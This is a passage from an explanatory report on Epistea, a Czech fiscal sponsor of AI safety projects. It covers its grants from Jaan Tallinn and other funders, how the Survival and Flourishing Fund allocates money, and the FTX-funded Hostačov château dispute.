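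If the researchers win funding, the funder makes a grant to the sponsor for that project alone. The sponsor accounts for this money separately from its own. The researchers decide what they need, and the sponsor checks that each expense fits the terms of the grant. The sponsor also pays the salaries and invoices, reports to the funder, and keeps part of the grant as an overhead fee. The details vary by sponsor.

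The researchers save time and get an accountant they could not have afforded alone. But the money legally belongs to the sponsor, so their staff wait for their salaries if it pays late, and they may lose the grant if it goes bankrupt. The sponsor earns a fee, but it has to answer for spending by people it does not manage. The funder deals with one established organization instead of many new ones, but the fee leaves a little less of each grant for the work.

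A sponsor can also spare its projects paperwork with American foundations if it already has an "equivalency determination", a finding that it is equivalent to an American public charity. Without one, a foundation must take extra steps before giving to a foreign group. According to Kulveit, the ESPR association had a determination in 2022, but it is unconfirmed whether Epistea has one.

Charles University could receive grants for ACS, but ACS may use Epistea because a small association can often hire people and pay bills faster than a large university. Not all of Epistea's clients need a sponsor in the European Union. The AI Futures Project, for example, is in Berkeley, California, and could have chosen an American sponsor.

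In 2024 Epistea was the receiving charity for four projects on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list, with grants worth $774,000. Ashgro, a competing American sponsor, received $817,000 for four projects and shared the grant for a fifth. By this measure Epistea was one of the larger fiscal sponsors in its field that year, despite its small staff.

### The grants from Jaan Tallinn

Most of Epistea's known grant money comes from Jaan Tallinn. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), in the second half of 2023 he gave $229,000 for Epistea itself, $243,500 for ACS and $186,000 for PIBBSS. Epistea's grant and nearly all of ACS's came through Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that paid in two instalments. The lower totals of $189,000 for Epistea and $58,000 for ACS leave out the first instalment.

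In 2024 the AI Futures Project was the largest recipient, at $505,000. Sentinel received $131,000, Simplex $74,000 and ACS $64,000. In 2025 the fund recommended $706,000 for ACS, $128,000 for Live Theory and $30,000 for Amplifying AI Safety.

The table adds the grants from two other funders for HAAISS and the ILIAD Odyssey.

| Project | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistea itself | $229,000 | – | – | $229,000 |
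| ACS | $243,500 | $64,000 | $706,000 | $1,013,500 |
| AI Futures Project | – | $505,000 | – | $505,000 |
| ILIAD Odyssey | – | – | $326,630 | $326,630 |
| HAAISS | – | $160,000 | $115,000 | $275,000 |
| PIBBSS | $186,000 | – | – | $186,000 |
| Sentinel | – | $131,000 | – | $131,000 |
| Live Theory | – | – | $128,000 | $128,000 |
| Simplex | – | $74,000 | – | $74,000 |
| Amplifying AI Safety | – | – | $30,000 | $30,000 |
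| Total | $658,500 | $934,000 | $1,305,630 | $2,898,130 |

Only about 8% of the $2.9 million was for Epistea's own use. The rest was for other people's projects, apart from whatever Epistea kept in fees. About 79% of the total came from Tallinn, so Epistea and its clients could lose most of this income if his priorities changed.

The total is approximate because the fund publishes most but not all of its recommendations, and Tallinn may drop a grant that proves too difficult to arrange. Epistea may also have received money from donors who don't publish their grants.

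Part of the 2025 money was also conditional. That year the fund introduced matching pledges, in which Tallinn promises to add to what a project raises from other donors, up to a limit. These pledges made up $306,000 of the grant to ACS and $70,000 of the grant to Live Theory. To receive the full pledge, ACS would have to raise $306,000 elsewhere if Tallinn matched donations one for one, or $102,000 if he gave three dollars for every dollar raised. The matching rates for these two projects and the amounts they raised are unconfirmed.

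Without the pledges, the 2025 total is $929,630, slightly below the total for 2024. The apparent growth between those years therefore depends on whether ACS and Live Theory found other donors. The pledges are a sensible idea, because they give projects a reason to look for money beyond Tallinn. Applicants also had a reason to accept the risk, because the fund's algorithm raised the evaluations of those who chose a pledge.

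### Why the amounts vary so much

ACS received $243,500 in one round, $64,000 in the next and then up to $706,000. The amounts varied partly because of how Tallinn distributes his money.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recruits evaluators called recommenders. Each recommender estimates how much good an additional dollar would do for each applicant, depending on how much the applicant already has. For instance, the first $50,000 might pay for a researcher whom a project badly needs, and the next $50,000 for something useful but less urgent. In the version the fund described in 2023, an algorithm then goes through the recommenders in turn, allocating money according to each one's estimates. The recommenders discuss the results and revise their estimates. Tallinn decides how much weight to give each recommender and can change the final amounts.

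The fund designed this process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone mildly likes. In 2025 it divided the recommenders into three "tracks", and those in the Freedom Track recommended $689,000 of the $706,000 for ACS. The six people in the Main Track recommended $17,000, and the Fairness Track recommended nothing. A year earlier the Freedom Track had recommended $12,000 for ACS.

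Two of the Freedom Track's three recommenders, Nell Watson and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, served in both years, so a new panel is unlikely to be the whole explanation. There was also more money to distribute, since the track recommended about $14 million in 2025, far more than the $2 million to $4 million the fund had expected. The ACS paper on gradual disempowerment, which appeared the same year, may have helped too.

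Funding research this way is reasonable, because a new line of work may look odd to most experts, and a committee that needed everyone's agreement would rarely support it. But a group that relies on two or three enthusiasts cannot easily plan ahead, because it could lose most of its income if one of them left or changed their mind. A researcher hired because of the 2025 grant has no assurance that another will follow.

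The fund pays some applicants before a round ends through "speculation grants", which it then subtracts from the final amount. The AI Futures Project received $190,000 of its 2024 grant early, and Amplifying AI Safety received all of its $30,000 early. Early payment is especially useful to new projects, which seldom have savings to live on while they wait for a decision.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million for 2026 and to announce its recommendations in the autumn. Whether Epistea or its clients are among the recipients is unconfirmed.

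### The summer school and the conference

The Long-Term Future Fund, which collects donations and makes grants to reduce existential risk, gave the summer school $160,000 in 2024 and $115,000 in 2025, or about $1,230 and $960 per planned participant. The actual cost per person may differ, since attendance may not have matched the plan and the school may have had other income.

Whether this is good value depends on how many participants do useful work they would not have done otherwise. If the 2025 school brought just two people into alignment research, the fund paid $57,500 for each of them, which would be cheap for a field that has trouble finding good researchers. If everyone who went on to such work would have done so anyway, the fund mostly paid for a pleasant and instructive week.

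Odyssey was more expensive. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) at first listed a $200,000 grant to Epistea for an "AI Safety Conference", and its support for the event eventually came to $326,630. That is at most about $3,270 for each of the more than 100 people expected, over three times the figure for the 2025 summer school.

Odyssey was a day longer, its tickets were free, and almost everything costs more in Berkeley than in Prague, which explains some of the difference. The two events also had different aims, so the cheaper one was not necessarily the better use of money.

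### What Epistea itself lives on

In May 2023 Epistea wrote that it had no institutional funding and relied on project-specific funding and overhead fees. It called this "not ideal" and asked for a long-term funder.

The $229,000 grant for general support came later that year. It was a considerable improvement because Epistea could spend the money on whatever it needed, including staff who work across several projects. But it comes to only about $57,000 for each of the four full-time employees Epistea had that May, so it could have paid the team for perhaps a year, before counting any contractors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 and 2025 lists include no other grant for Epistea itself, so Epistea may never have found a long-term funder.

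The fees are unlikely to have filled the gap. Fiscal sponsors commonly charge 5% to 10%, though Epistea's rate is unconfirmed. At those rates, it would have earned $133,000 to $267,000 over three years on the roughly $2.7 million for other people's projects, or at most about $89,000 a year. This would pay for some accounting and administration, but hardly for a team that also organizes events and runs a house. Epistea would have needed other income, such as payment for organizing events, membership fees from Fixed Point or grants missing from the table.

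A percentage fee also makes some clients much more profitable than others. At 10%, Epistea would earn $50,500 from the AI Futures Project grant and $3,000 from the Amplifying AI Safety grant. The larger project probably needs more work, but not 17 times as much, because even a small project needs its own accounts and report. Small projects with many receipts can easily cost a sponsor more than they bring in. A sponsor that accepts them is either subsidizing them with fees from larger clients or hoping they will grow.

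When projects grow, however, they may set up their own organizations, as the AI Futures Project and PIBBSS had by 2025. That year the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $2,035,000 for the AI Futures Project and $1,014,000 for PIBBSS, nearly all of PIBBSS's as a matching pledge. Together these two grants exceed everything in the table. With a 10% fee, Epistea could have received about $305,000 from them, more than its one grant for general support.

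This is a good outcome for the projects, and much of the point of fiscal sponsorship is to help people work before they have their own organization. But it means Epistea can lose income when a client succeeds. A funder who values the service therefore has good reason to pay for some of it directly, as Tallinn did in 2023, instead of expecting fees to cover everything.

### The Hostačov château

The ESPR association ran into trouble over a project it sponsored, an events venue. In July 2022 it received about $4.5 million for the venue from the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Kotíková had applied for the grant and led the project. About $3.5 million went on Château Hostačov, a former hotel in the Czech highlands, according to a Forbes report quoted by the blog Balloon Juice. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried,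 of fraud.

Kulveit, who chaired the association, said it was only the fiscal sponsor and did not run the venue. The château belonged to a separate organization, which Kotíková headed but did not name. There is no evidence that this organization was Epistea.

In *ESPR should return the FTX funded chateau*, a forum user urged Kotíková and ESPR to give the money back, arguing that "we" should not profit from what looked like fraud. The user had found no mention of the château on the forum or the organizations' websites, and wanted them to disclose purchases of this size in future.

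Kotíková replied that she knew of no legal way to return the money that would reliably get it to the customers who had lost it, and that she would wait for the bankruptcy proceedings. She said she had always planned to announce the purchase, and that if the venue did not prove useful, its owner could sell it and spend the money on other projects.

Kulveit added that the recipients had acted in good faith and could not have been expected to detect a fraud that everyone else had missed. He thought Czech law would probably forbid a non-profit from sending a donation meant for a specific purpose to a private company in the Bahamas. He also said it would have been odd to announce the purchase before it was complete.

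The legal difficulty justified a delay in returning the money, but not keeping it permanently. Kotíková seems to have accepted this. According to the critic's account of a report by the Czech news site iRozhlas, she was ready to return the money if asked.

The critic had the better case on disclosure. Kulveit said the purchase was completed in mid-October, and the critic pointed out that the organizers could have announced it then or in the following two months. Kotíková, writing after FTX's collapse, said the transaction had been finalized only that week. Even so, the organizers could have briefly announced in July that ESPR had accepted $4.5 million for a venue, without identifying the building or endangering the sale.

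Any settlement with FTX's bankruptcy estate is unconfirmed, as are the owner's name and the château's present use.
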